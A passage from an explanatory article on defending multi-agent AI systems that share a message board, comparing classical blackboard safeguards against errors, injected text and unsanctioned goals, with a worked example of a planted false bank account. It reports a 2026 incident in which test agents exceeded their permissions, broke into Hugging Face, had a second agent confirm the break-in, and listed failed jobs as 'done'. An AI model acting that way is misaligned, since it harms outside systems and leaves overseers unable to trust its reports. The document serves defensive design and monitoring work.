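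SEAgent's design also assumes that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile text prompts them to, but in July 2026 agents did so without that prompting. Limits on actions can still help with unsanctioned goals, because a rule against using somebody else's credentials applies whatever the agent's reasons. However, SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so it can block only the actions its rule writers anticipated.

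### What operators record, and what OpenAI changed

A log lets operators trace a bad entry and find the work that relied on it, though it doesn't block anything. The log should be kept where agents can't alter it, and it should record what the software observed as well as what agents reported. In Mao and colleagues' DeLM, for example, the software tracks whether each agent is still running instead of asking the agents. The Agent Board, by contrast, listed three failed jobs as "done".

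Someone also has to act on the log. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the message board in May and June and let the tests continue. The changes that OpenAI announced in August address this and several of the other points:

- It is isolating risky tests more strictly, narrowing their network access, and restricting or replacing the shared services they can reach.
- It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its research, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
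- It is building tools to stop whole categories of tests quickly.
- It is training models to resist manipulation through channels that nobody has verified.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that estimate already knowing how the incident unfolded, so the estimate doesn't show how the monitoring would handle a group of agents that behaved differently. The new pause rule also means some false alarms will interrupt legitimate research. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its public coding agent cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1 percent of the baseline.

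### Classical devices against modern threats

The designers of classical systems built their safeguards for honest mistakes. Some also help against the other two threats:

| Classical device | Errors | Injected text | Unsanctioned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed levels and labels | Block malformed entries, not false ones | Block instructions if no field accepts free text | Limit what agents can propose |
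| Credibility ratings | Help if someone has calibrated them | Fail if the writer can set them | Little help: they measure truth, not permission |
| Evidence links | Expose repeats of one source | Help with cleanup, not with the first reader | Show how the goal spread |
| Rival hypotheses | Keep the right answer available | Little help | Keep other plans visible |
| Independent checks | Help if the checkers use different evidence | Fail if the checker obeys the same text | Help only if the checker knows what is permitted |
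| Central scheduling | Gives neglected work a turn | Helps if the scheduler doesn't obey entries | Can refuse work outside the task |
| Discounting outside results | Reduces distraction, but also delays good results | Lowers the entry's rank without removing it | No help if the goal starts inside the group |

**Typed levels.** Hearsay-II's fixed vocabulary could not express an instruction. A format is much weaker if even one field accepts any text, as the messages in folder names showed. Strict formats also prevent agents from reporting things that no designer expected, and the ability to report such things is much of the reason to use language models. As a compromise, designers can use fixed fields for anything that triggers an action, such as a payee or an amount, and free text for explanations. Agents will still read the explanations, so this reduces the risk from injected text but does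 not remove it.

**Ratings.** Unlike a sensor that is wrong at random, an attacker has a reason to manipulate its own rating. In the simulated town described earlier, hostile text containing a request for the top importance score received that score every time. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the guard's ratings where agents can't change them. Their results without an answer key show how hard it is to find a good independent basis for those ratings.

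Linking each entry to its source would have shown the payment agent that its three entries all rested on one web page, but not that the page was fake. If the records agent had kept the old account number beside the new one instead of overwriting it, the payment agent would at least have seen that there was a choice to make.

**Independent checks.** If two checks each miss 10 percent of false entries, together they miss 1 percent when their failures are independent and 10 percent when they miss the same entries. Two copies of a model reading the same page are likely to be closer to 10 percent. Checking whether an entry is true can even help an unsanctioned goal, as when a second agent confirmed that the first break-in at Hugging Face had worked.

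**Central scheduling.** Hearsay-II's scheduler could not take orders from entries on the blackboard, but a language model in the same role might follow instructions planted in them. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central model plans the work and separate models run the tools. Injected text succeeded 3 to 6 percent of the time when it reached only one of the separate models, and 43 to 55 percent of the time when it reached the central planner. A scheduler therefore needs fixed rules, or at least should not read untrusted entries in full.

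**Discounting.** In the billing team, discounting web findings would make the payment agent slower to use the false account number, but the agent might still use it if nothing else on the board mentioned the supplier's account. Discounting would also delay the use of the research agent's correct findings.

### The false note on a protected board

With several of these safeguards in place, the false account number takes a different route:

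1. The research agent posts the number on a research board that the payment agent cannot read. The form requires a source, and the store adds the author's name and the label "untrusted: web".
2. The note passes the check on its form, because the page exists and the link is valid. The gate to the billing board holds it, since it comes from outside and has no second source.
3. The records agent may see the held note but cannot overwrite the supplier's record with it. It adds the number as a rival to the old one, and the label goes with it.
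4. The reporting agent writes that the supplier "may have a new account". Its entry links to the same web page, so it does not count as a second source.
5. The payment agent tries to use the new number. The software finds the label, blocks the payment and asks an employee to call the supplier on the phone number already on file.
6. The supplier says that its account has not changed. The operator follows the links forward from the note, marks the entries that relied on it as false, and leaves the original in the log.

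If the supplier had changed banks, the same steps would have delayed a correct payment until somebody made the call. The protection also depends on the label staying attached through step 3. If the records agent retypes the number and the store treats the new entry as the agent's own work, the software accepts the account as trusted and sends the $20,000.
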